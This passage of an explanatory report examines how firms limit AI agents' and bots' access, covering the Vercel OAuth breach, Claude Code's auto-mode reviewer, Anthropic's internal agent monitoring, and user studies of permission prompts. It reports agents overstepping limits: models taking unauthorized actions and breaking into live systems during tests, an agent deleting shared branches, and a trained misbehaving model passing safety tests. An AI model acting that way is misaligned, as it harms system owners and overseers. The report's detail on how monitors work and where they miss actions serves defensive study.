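Firms seem to have limited risk mainly by choosing simple tasks for bots, not by fitting each bot's access to its job. The evidence that they chose simple tasks is fairly good, because the advice to start with simple, rule-based work is so consistent. The evidence that they didn't fit access to the job is weaker. Attended bots inherit their users' permissions, and the interviews and audits describe access that nobody tracked or removed. But Li and colleagues compared the permissions of apps connected to Google accounts with what the apps needed, and none of these studies did the same for bots. The GSA auditors showed that the agency hadn't documented its bots' access properly, but they didn't show that the access was too broad.

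Choosing simple tasks is a reasonable strategy, but it offers less protection than it appears to, because a bot repeats its mistakes. Suppose the invoice bot enters 400 invoices a day, and a supplier that sends 5 percent of them changes its layout, so that the bot overstates each of those by $50. If the manager releases the payments without noticing, the loss is

400 × 0.05 × $50 × (working days until someone notices)

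or $1,000 a day. An employee who reads the logs every week and spots the problem would limit it to about $5,000. If nobody looks until a yearly review, it could reach $250,000. The task is equally simple in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the kind of monitoring that GSA had required and never carried out.

The script was probably what protected firms that gave their bots broad access. GSA argued this to the auditors, saying that a bot can't delete or overwrite data unless someone has programmed it to. The script doesn't stop a thief who has the bot's password, but it does keep the bot from accessing the bank account on its own. An AI agent that chooses its own steps has no such script, so the same clerk's account would give it far more freedom.

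## How firms decide what AI agents may do

An AI agent has no script to keep it to its task, so a firm has to limit it in other ways. Before the agent starts work, administrators can decide which outside apps employees may connect to their work accounts, or insist on approving each one. They can also use managed settings to control what an agent may do on every employee's computer, and employees can't loosen those settings. The firm can give the agent its own account, as some firms do for RPA bots. Once the agent is running, the firm can make it stop and wait for a person after a set number of steps, and can log its actions so that security staff can trace them later.

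Few individuals have any of this, which is a good reason to expect firms to judge better. But a firm also has more people who can make a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one employee in 200 would give an untested AI tool full access to their work account. In a firm of 400 people, the chance that at least one does so is about 87 percent (1 − 0.995^400). An intruder needs only one such connection, so the other employees' care doesn't help much. A central rule could help a great deal if somebody sets one and the administrator doesn't approve every request out of habit.

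### What developers say about their limits

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) describe in unusual detail how firms limit agents. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described agents already in use or in a pilot. Of the 60 who answered a question about steps, 68 percent said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent said it took fewer than five.

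In 16 of the 20 interviews, the agent followed a sequence that its developers had laid out. One agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It works by itself within each stage but can't change the order, so it is closer to a robotic process automation (RPA) bot than the word "agent" suggests. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't reach live systems.

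Teams also restricted agents' access. One agent investigates faults in live systems and writes a bug report, but leaves changes to an engineer. Another, like an attended RPA bot, has the same permissions as the employee using it. That stops a junior employee from using the agent to open a director's files, but it doesn't limit the agent to the access its task requires.

A step limit mainly contains mistakes that build up. If each step independently has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in n steps is

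1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 5 percent after five steps, 10 percent after ten and 63 percent after 100. But a limit of ten steps does nothing about an agent that deletes a database on its first.

The teams had adopted these limits mostly to make the agents' work reliable. They told Pan and colleagues that they put quality and correctness ahead of security, and relied on designs such as read-only access to provide security. In the survey, 38 percent ranked technical performance as their top priority, 17 percent compliance, and 3 percent governance. Yet 69 percent of the agents retrieved confidential data, which a read-only agent can't damage but can leak. As with RPA, firms seem to have reduced some risks as a by-product of trying to make the software work.

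The step counts probably overstate how deliberate the limits were. An agent that answers an employee's question in four steps, then waits for the next one, counts as tightly limited even if nobody chose a limit. The researchers also recruited through their own networks and events for agent developers, so the percentages don't describe firms in general. They recorded what developers said about their systems without inspecting the permissions, though they plan to audit some directly. Outsiders usually learn what access an AI tool actually had only after someone has misused it.

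### The Vercel breach

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps for other businesses, had such a case in April 2026. It began with an office suite for consumers that Context.ai, a small AI company, released in June 2025. The suite's agents could build documents and take actions in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee later signed up with a work account and chose "Allow All", according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant those broad permissions in the company's Google Workspace, which holds its email and documents.

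In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud systems. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, told one customer, and shut down the consumer product. It learned only in April, partly from information Vercel supplied, that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens belonging to some of its consumer users. The intrusion may have started with an infected computer. The Hacker News (2026) reports that another security firm, Hudson Rock, traced password-stealing software to a Context.ai employee in February.

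The attacker used one of the stolen tokens to enter Vercel's Workspace. According to Vercel's bulletin (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved through Vercel's systems until they could read customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and keys to other services. Vercel stores variables marked "sensitive" in a form that nobody can read back, and it found no evidence that the attacker had obtained any of those, but the attacker could decrypt the rest.

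The two statements don't explain how a single token led to control of a whole account. Vercel traces the breach to Context.ai and doesn't mention "Allow All" or its own settings. The account of those settings comes from Context.ai, which lost the tokens.

Four decisions contributed to the breach, and a different one at any of these points could have stopped it or reduced the damage:

| Who decided | What they did | What could have helped |
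|---|---|---|
| The employee | Connected an outside tool to a work account and allowed everything | Trying the tool with a personal account that held no company data |
| Vercel's administrators | Apparently left employees free to make such grants | Blocking outside apps until an administrator had approved them |
| Context.ai | Told one customer in March and missed the stolen tokens | Cancelling every user's token at once, if the attacker hadn't yet used them |
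| Vercel's product team | Left variables readable unless a customer marked them sensitive | Making "sensitive" the default |

The administrators probably had the best chance to prevent it. The employee could hardly have known how well Context.ai protected its tokens, and most employees have no reason to think about it. An administrator can ask the company, or refuse any consumer product that requests access to the whole account, but that would still have failed if the administrator had approved the request without checking. The protection for sensitive variables didn't require anyone to stay vigilant once a customer had turned it on, and it seems to have worked even after the other safeguards failed.

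The attacker took the token and used it without the agent, so permission prompts would have made no difference. Neither statement suggests that Context.ai's agent did anything its user hadn't wanted. By trusting an AI tool, the employee was also trusting every computer on which the tool's maker worked.

### The theft of tokens from Salesloft Drift

Attackers had already used this method on a larger scale in 2025 against Drift, Salesloft's chat product, which connects to customers' business systems. They stole OAuth tokens and used them to get into the systems of hundreds of customers, Yagub Rahimov, head of the security company Polygraf AI, told IT Brief UK.

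Rahimov says the two breaches worked the same way. That is true of the theft, but the decisions before it may have been different. Vercel wasn't a customer of Context.ai, and the connection came from an employee who had signed up for a consumer product. Requiring an administrator's approval protects a firm against tools it wouldn't have chosen, but not against a break-in at a supplier it trusts. A firm that had bought Drift and connected it on purpose would have approved it. Such a firm would have needed narrower scopes (where the provider offered any), tokens that expired sooner, or an alarm when a familiar app suddenly started copying unusual amounts of data.

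Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security, quoted in The Hacker News, points out that neither attack required a new AI technique. He thinks AI agents make the problem worse because their makers hold broad permissions from many customers at once and are often young companies without mature security. Both executives sell security products, but Blasco's reasoning is sound, since an agent that works across email, documents and calendars needs access to all of them. Firms that judge each supplier separately can miss this concentration of risk, because a small company with 500 customers may have access to far more data than any one of those customers would think of protecting.

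### Firms that let an automated reviewer decide

By the summer of 2026, some firms were letting coding agents run far beyond ten steps. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, describes three companies that use Claude Code's auto mode. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, the engineer Kai Zhou started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes.

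Nuro would not switch off permission checks altogether because its security and legal staff considered that too dangerous. Zhou therefore began building his own reviewer, in which a small AI model approved routine actions, about 90 percent of the total, and sent anything sensitive to a person. He dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode. In this case, the firm's central judgement seems to have been better than that of the many individuals who run Claude Code with the checks off.

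People at all three companies kept some actions for themselves:

- Zhou approves anything that goes to other teams, such as comments on a colleague's code, and Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous deletion commands outright.
- Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, checks each action by hand when an agent is working on live infrastructure. Gusto also sends its agents' connections to other software through a proxy, a checkpoint that inspects requests and restricts the tools they can use.
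- Evan Magnussen, a manager at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages, because he doesn't like Claude to act for him when he is communicating with another person.

These exceptions match what the students who used OpenClaw wanted: to approve actions that other people would see and that nobody could take back. They are also actual settings and habits rather than answers about an imagined agent. But employers set only the outer limits. Within them, Kunsman and Zhou make most decisions themselves, including when to turn auto mode off. A less careful colleague with the same settings could keep it on while an agent changed the live systems.

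Anthropic picked these companies to promote its product, so they show what careful customers do, and can't show how common such care is.

### How much Anthropic delegates to Claude

Anthropic delegates more work to AI agents than its customers do. In September 2026, it estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate as one of three measures meant to help outsiders follow what happens inside AI companies.

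The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26 percent figure. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90 percent of the work but was fully autonomous in none of it.

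Claude therefore rated its own contribution, and misreading the records could affect the whole estimate. That error could explain the rise only if it had grown a great deal since February, so the trend is more believable than the exact level. The estimate also measures who does the work, not what Claude may do without permission. For example, an agent can lead a research task from inside a sandbox while a person decides what happens to the result.

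About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report. A monitoring system screened every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 actions that month. IT之家 reports that a second system checks finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review, and passes the 50 or so most urgent, about one in 2,000, to people.

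A low block rate is as ambiguous as a high approval rate, because the screen may be missing a lot. Suppose that it catches 89 percent of harmful actions, as Claude Code's automated reviewer did in Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, and that every block was correct. The misses would then number

21,000 × (0.11 ÷ 0.89)

or about 2,600 harmful actions in August. If most of the blocks were false alarms, the number would be much smaller. Anthropic could narrow this down by planting harmful actions in the stream and publishing the share that the screen stops.

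Firms can't realistically have people read everything agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many now spend time building tools to monitor the agents instead.

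OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, people at both companies keep formal authority. Whether they also keep real authority depends on how much they can find out before deciding, and they increasingly learn about the work from other agents' summaries and alerts.

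Outsiders can check little of this. The evaluation group METR had extensive access to Anthropic in the autumn to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that might help competitors, which is believable, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

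### The evidence firms ask for first

Before giving agents more authority, firms mostly collect evidence about how well the agents do their work. Three quarters of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks with known answers. They relied on user feedback and comparing versions of the agent in use. Users will complain about an agent that writes bad reports, but a rare and serious fault may not occur during the trial.

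Gusto at least looked at what its reviewer was doing. Its team found that about 10 percent of session transcripts since mid-May contained a blocked action, which Vorwerck offers as evidence that the reviewer is doing real work. But false alarms could produce the same figure. In an earlier test at Anthropic, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. At that rate, about 10 percent of sessions would contain a block if each consisted of 26 harmless actions:

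1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 0.10

Kunsman says the blocks he saw made sense, which is some evidence against this explanation, though he is one user and reported few blocks. Gusto could settle the question by having someone judge a sample of the blocked actions and a sample of those the reviewer allowed.

Anthropic tests its models much more thoroughly than that, but its tests also measure skill better than they measure rare harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026. This result is a reason to let Claude choose more of the steps, but it is little evidence of what Claude would do if it could finish a task only by breaking a rule.

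Tests before a model's release are supposed to answer that second question, but Anthropic's failed to in 2026. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, the company acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. Its researchers also deliberately trained a model to misbehave and found that it could look largely normal on broad safety tests, as eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports. A firm that buys an agent will usually know less about it than its developer did, so good results in the developer's tests are not enough to justify wide access to valuable systems.

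### What firms narrowed after something went wrong

Those break-ins also show how a firm reacts to an incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases, disclosed on 30 July, in which models reached the internet because an outside company had misconfigured a test environment. Anthropic had turned off the models' usual cyber safeguards for the tests. In a fourth case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions.

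Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own, then resumed them with tighter limits. Outside testers now have to confirm before every test that the environment is isolated, and keep it offline by default. According to eSecurity Planet, Anthropic also reduced standing access to systems that hold its models and customers' data, and now blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters unless someone allows it. These last changes apply well beyond the faulty test environment, and they protect the company even when nobody is watching. OpenAI had also paused some model work over safety concerns, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

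Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, welcomed the pauses but told Fortune (2026) that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. He wants companies to slow down in predictable ways that others can verify, rather than deciding case by case.

The incidents don't seem to have reduced how much work Anthropic gives Claude. The 26 percent estimate is for August, the month after the disclosure. Restricting tests and network access while delegating more research can be sensible, because the models in the tests were running without their normal safeguards. But Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task", and a model could also act this way during ordinary research.

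Vercel's response was narrower. In April it made "sensitive" the default for new environment variables, which protects customers who never look at the setting. All the changes Vercel lists in its bulletin are to the product it sells, including clearer activity logs and a security overview for teams. Vercel doesn't say in the bulletin whether an employee can still connect an outside AI tool to a work account and choose "Allow All".

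## Whether better permission interfaces lead to better decisions

To compare permission interfaces, researchers need to know how many harmful actions people stopped, how many useful ones they allowed, and how much effort these decisions took. The number of harmful actions stopped means little on its own, since a person who refused every request would stop them all but get no work done.

### Writing rules in advance

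Standing rules might reduce approval fatigue, because a person decides only once what an agent may spend or delete. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested such rules with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of email and travel plans. The day's tasks required 11 of the 18 actions the assistant proposed. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass nobody had requested.

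One group approved or denied all 18 actions. A second group decided on only ten, including all seven cases of overreach, because an AI model had already allowed the other eight. A third group first set a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| How permissions worked | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
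|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model refers some actions | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Write standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95 percent confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points). People with rules also blocked less than the second group, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Most actions the tasks required went ahead in all three groups.

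Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most of the rules left the decision for later. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 by hand, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

The rules didn't save much effort either. Participants with rules answered about seven fewer prompts than those who approved everything, but five of the 18 actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically whatever rules people wrote. The rules themselves therefore saved only about two prompts per person. The difference in total time, including the time spent writing rules, was too uncertain to count as a saving. Rules might save time in longer use, since people write them only once.

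Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. Before the simulated day, participants had judged two examples of each kind of action. In 66 of the 140 cases, participants who set rules had judged the two examples differently, and they chose "ask" in 53 of those cases. Someone who would let the assistant pay a necessary fee but not buy an optional extra can't express that with one rule about spending. But in 22 cases participants had answered "allow" twice or "never" twice, and they chose the matching rule in only 11 of them.

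It's harder to explain why people with rules then approved so much when the assistant asked:

| Overreach action | Approved by people who decided on every action | Approved by people with rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
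| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |

The second column leaves out people whose rules had already handled the action automatically, so it may be missing the most cautious people. That can't explain the whole gap. Even if the people with rules had refused every action their rules handled, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54 percent, compared with 40 percent in the group that approved everything.

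Perhaps someone who has chosen "ask" for spending expects prompts about it, so a prompt doesn't suggest that anything is wrong. This is a guess, because Yan didn't collect participants' reasons. Participants with rules also approved 24 of the 56 requests in which the assistant asked to do something they had earlier said it should never do.

People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, with no reliable difference between groups. An interface designer who relied on satisfaction surveys would have missed the weaker protection.

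### How much the rules experiment can show

The study took participants about 11 minutes on average, including the questionnaires, and none of their own money or messages were at stake. The groups were also small. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people only for the group with rules. The 16 people in that group before the addition blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved everything, so the extra recruits didn't create the result.

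Overreach also isn't always harmful. Most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport, and some may have decided they wanted the insurance. Approving an offer that turns out to be useful isn't a failure of supervision. But the same pattern appeared for private messages and the public post, where the benefit to the user is less clear.

A real product would probably protect people less well than these rules did, because software would have to work out which rule applies to each tool, whereas a researcher checked every assignment in the experiment. Yan separately had an AI model classify 120 tools from their names and descriptions, then simulated "never" rules. The model failed to stop 14 percent of the tools that a rule should have blocked, and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the others. Referring doubtful cases to the user lowered the share of missed tools to 11 percent but raised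 the share wrongly stopped to 7 percent. Many of the tools were deliberately difficult, so the error rates in ordinary use could be lower.

The experiment tested broad categories, and narrower rules might work better. For example, after a user approves several messages to her sister, an assistant could suggest a rule that lets it message her sister without asking but requires approval for messages to anyone else. Yan proposes rules like this but didn't test them.

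### Why these people blocked more than the coding testers

People asked to approve each action in this experiment blocked about 60 percent of the overreach, or 68 percent if we leave out the harmless call to the airport. By comparison, Anthropic's professional testers blocked 13.6 percent of dangerous commands.

The wording probably explains part of the difference. "Permanently delete an old work timesheet" is easy to understand, but even a programmer may not be able to tell what a shell command will delete. The two groups also had different tasks. The testers were trying to write software, and the prompts interrupted them. Yan's participants only had to supervise, and their instructions compared the task to overseeing a new assistant.

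The participants also saw overreach more often, in seven of their 18 prompts, so anyone who missed the first case soon had another chance to become suspicious. Each tester saw only one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The number of prompts matters less than it might seem, because the testers blocked only about 17 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

Finally, the testers had to recognize danger in a project that wasn't theirs, while the others mainly had to notice that the assistant was doing something outside the day's tasks. Anthropic could test how much wording matters by repeating its experiment with the same commands and adding a plain description to half of the prompts.

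Cutting the number of prompts didn't obviously help in the short simulated day. The second group answered eight fewer prompts than the first and still saw every overreaching action, but blocked slightly fewer of them. This is discouraging for systems that refer only doubtful actions to a person, although 18 prompts may be too few to cause approval fatigue.

### Approving a plan instead of each action

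Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of action prompts. This difference doesn't establish that people should approve plans rather than individual actions, because many rejections probably reflect taste, and the rejection rate doesn't measure how often people notice a dangerous step.

Even careful readers can't catch every problem by reading a plan. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of a project. The agent deleted branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Most people would have approved a plan with "clean up old branches" as a step, because the mistake was visible only in the command.

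*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested user checks on both an AI assistant's plan and the steps it took to carry it out. In a simulation, 248 people used the assistant for six everyday tasks. Participants either accepted the assistant's plan as it was or could edit it. They then either let the assistant carry out the plan or checked each step and could correct it. Each participant used one of the four combinations.

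| Task completed correctly | No checks | Checked steps | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The effect depended on where the mistake was. The currency plan combined two transactions in one step, so the assistant carried out only one of them unless someone split the step. The alarm plan was correct, and people's edits made it worse. The trip plan was also correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and some people who checked the steps noticed. Averaged over all the tasks, no difference in success was statistically significant.

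Being involved didn't teach people when to trust the assistant. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, 79 to 97 percent trusted each of the three flawed ones, and those who could edit them were no better at telling good plans from bad. Participants also found the work more demanding when they had to edit plans and check steps.

The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so the success rates are out of date. The editing tool also had unusual formatting rules, which probably made it easy to damage a good plan. The result about trust may be less dated, because a neat, numbered plan looks competent whether or not it is right, and newer models write more convincing plans.

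The timing of confirmations affects users' effort. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), an experiment with 48 people, confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut task time by 13.5 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred it. The paper also reports that people disliked having to confirm everything at the end. This is probably because a mistake in an early step can spoil all the later ones.

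Checking an agent's plan and then some of its riskier steps seems sensible, since each check can catch mistakes that the other misses. But people who skip one check may skip both. In the survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, those who gave their agents more autonomy in planning were also more likely to approve actions without close review, for all seven types of action.

### Predicting what a person would allow

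Software could also learn a user's preferences and answer prompts for her. Wu, Yang and colleagues built such a system from their 205 participants' answers about sharing data. In one part, an AI model reads the person's earlier decisions and some background, such as their age and trust in AI. The other part finds people who made similar decisions and passes on what they chose.

The system was 85.1 percent accurate overall. When Wu and colleagues counted only its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4 percent, but those predictions covered just 26 percent of requests, and the user would have to answer the rest. Across all requests, the system would have shared data in about 15 percent of the cases where the user had refused.

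It also needs a record of the user's earlier decisions. Without any, its accuracy was 66.9 percent. A system that shared everything would have scored 69 percent, because people allowed most requests in the test data. With decisions from one to four earlier tasks, accuracy rose to 77.7 percent.

The test included only decisions to "always share" or "never share", which people had chosen, on average, for fewer than half of the requests. For the others, they wanted the assistant to ask again next time, much as Yan's participants mostly chose "ask". The accuracy figures therefore cover only the cases where people had already made up their minds, which are probably the easiest to predict.

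People were more restrictive when the assistant mistakenly requested data it didn't need, which it did in a quarter of the permission questions. When all the requests were necessary, 68 percent of participants chose "never share" at least once, compared with 79 percent when some were unnecessary. The share who chose "always share" at least once fell from 83 to 74 percent. Wu and colleagues suggest that mistakes make users less willing to grant permissions. But the comparison is between different requests, and refusing to share data that an assistant doesn't need is good judgement. To show that mistakes damage trust, a study would have to check whether people also become stricter about later, legitimate requests.

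Participants still made many mistakes. When the assistant asked for unnecessary data that they thought was necessary, they shared it 78 percent of the time. A system that learns from these decisions will repeat them. It could save people a great deal of effort, but its accuracy measures how often it agrees with the user, who may be granting too much.

### How an automated reviewer decides

An automated reviewer doesn't have to imitate the user's habits. Claude Code's auto mode instead checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorized it. Anthropic's account of how it built the mode describes the process:

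1. Claude Code lets through actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, and actions covered by the user's own narrow rules.
2. It also allows edits to files inside the project, since the user can inspect and reverse them later.
3. Almost everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands and requests to outside services. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something harmful, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions.
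4. The reviewer compares the action with more than 20 rules about what to block, such as destroying data, sending it to outsiders or weakening security. It then looks for exceptions and for evidence that the user authorized the action.
5. A quick check comes first and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the reviewer considers the same evidence again more carefully, and often lets the action through.
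6. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running where it can't ask anyone, it stops.

Suppose a user tells an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent finds several jobs and picks the one with the most similar name. The reviewer blocks the cancellation because the user never named that job and it could belong to a colleague. A person clicking through prompts might see only a command to cancel a job, which is what she asked for.

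Withholding evidence from the reviewer makes some actions harder to judge. If the agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. The slower check removes most of the false alarms but lets a few additional dangerous actions through.

When auto mode was still optional, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments, where an agent can do less damage.

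Returning the decision to a person after repeated blocks might work better than asking about everything. These prompts are rare and follow several warnings, which makes them more like the browser alerts that most people heeded. But in Yan's experiment, people approved 46 percent of the overreaching actions that a model had referred to them. Anthropic hasn't reported how often users make the right decision when auto mode returns a decision to them.

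### Results from real sessions

The best evidence from real use is a comparison by Anthropic, which found serious unrequested harm in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of flagged sessions in auto mode.

Both shares depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100,000 sessions in each mode and that 63 in each contain serious harm. The safety systems flag all 63, along with some harmless sessions:

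| | Harmful sessions | All flagged sessions | Share of flagged sessions with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 63 | 1,000 | 6.3% |
| Auto mode | 63 | 2,625 | 2.4% |

The two modes are equally safe in this example, yet the percentages match Anthropic's. Nothing suggests that the safety systems really flagged auto mode so much more often, but Anthropic doesn't give the numbers that would rule it out.

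Users chose which mode to use, which could bias the comparison in either direction. For example, some may have saved auto mode for longer and more ambitious tasks, making it look less safe than it is. Anthropic could avoid both problems by randomly assigning new users to a mode and reporting harm as a share of all their sessions.

The evidence on useful work has a similar weakness. Among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, people who used it produced about 25 percent more pull requests. Some of that increase probably comes from working without interruptions, but people with more code to write also have more reason to turn the mode on.

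Anthropic also commissioned a test of attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads. None succeeded against its latest models in auto mode, but only 0.09 percent succeeded with permission checks switched off, so the test can't show much about what the reviewer adds.

### Prompts that state the consequence

Better permission prompts could help people with the decisions they still have to make. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file called report.csv and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the prompt that sending the file would break the instruction.

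In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four prompts for the situation the title describes. They assigned 80 volunteers, 20 to each prompt, and each volunteer made 12 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
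|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last prompt showed the user's original restriction, followed by an explanation that the agent had built the attachment from the full invoices and that approving would send it to the auditor. The prompt didn't state that this broke the restriction, so the volunteer still had to work that out.

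Most of the improvement came from giving people more of the relevant facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further. The adjusted difference from the log was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When requests depended on a chain of earlier steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 with either prompt.

Whether the consequence prompt is worth the extra time depends on the stakes. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, each email had an expected loss of $5 if nobody reviewed it. Compared with the short description, the consequence prompt would catch another 30.8 percent of harmful emails, saving $1.54 per email. The extra 17 seconds would cost about 17 cents at $36 an hour. Refusing another 5.9 percent of harmless emails would cost about 18 cents if each would have saved $3 of effort. The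 net gain would be about $1.19 per email.

The same prompt would waste time on a label change with an expected loss of one cent. A programmer who spent 33 seconds on each of 200 prompts a day would lose almost two hours. Prompts like this make sense only for a few consequential actions, after rules or an automated reviewer has handled the rest.

People would probably catch fewer harmful requests in ordinary use, which would also make the gain smaller. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, and someone who sees one harmful request in a thousand will have less reason to read closely. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest varying how often harmful requests appear.

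The researchers also haven't tested what happens when the stated consequence is wrong. Every statement in the experiment was correct, but a real product would need software to trace where each file came from. They built a system to do this, and it caught 89 percent of the violations in a separate test. A confident but incomplete summary could make people less careful. The researchers cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which an interface that helped people find an agent's errors faster also increased their false confidence.

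### Undo and delay

If people often approve the wrong thing, software can make those mistakes easier to undo. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer. The agent works as if the changes were real, and the user can undo them or make them permanent at the end of the session. If the agent deletes a project by mistake, the original files are still there.

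If confirmation comes at the end, the user reviews what the agent has done, which is easier to judge than a command it wants to run. But she may face a long list of changes when she would rather be finished, and participants in *When Should Users Check?* disliked leaving confirmation until the end. Researchers could test whether users would find a harmful change in such a list by planting one.

An automated reviewer can inspect a command's results instead. The system in *Shall We Approve?* runs each command in an isolated environment, has a model judge the effects, and reverses them if they look harmful. However, its tests used benchmark tasks without human participants.

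Undo works best for files on the user's own computer. It can't guarantee the return of a payment or make a supplier forget a confidential price. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information between sessions, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to reverse what an agent had done. Even fewer offered a way to reverse effects outside the agent's own system, such as payments.

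Delay can help with some of these actions, because an email that hasn't been sent is easy to cancel. Yan suggests a short countdown before reversible actions, during which the user could stop the agent, and an option to undo the action afterwards. The countdown is level 6 on the older automation scale, where the human has a limited time to veto. Yan didn't test either idea.

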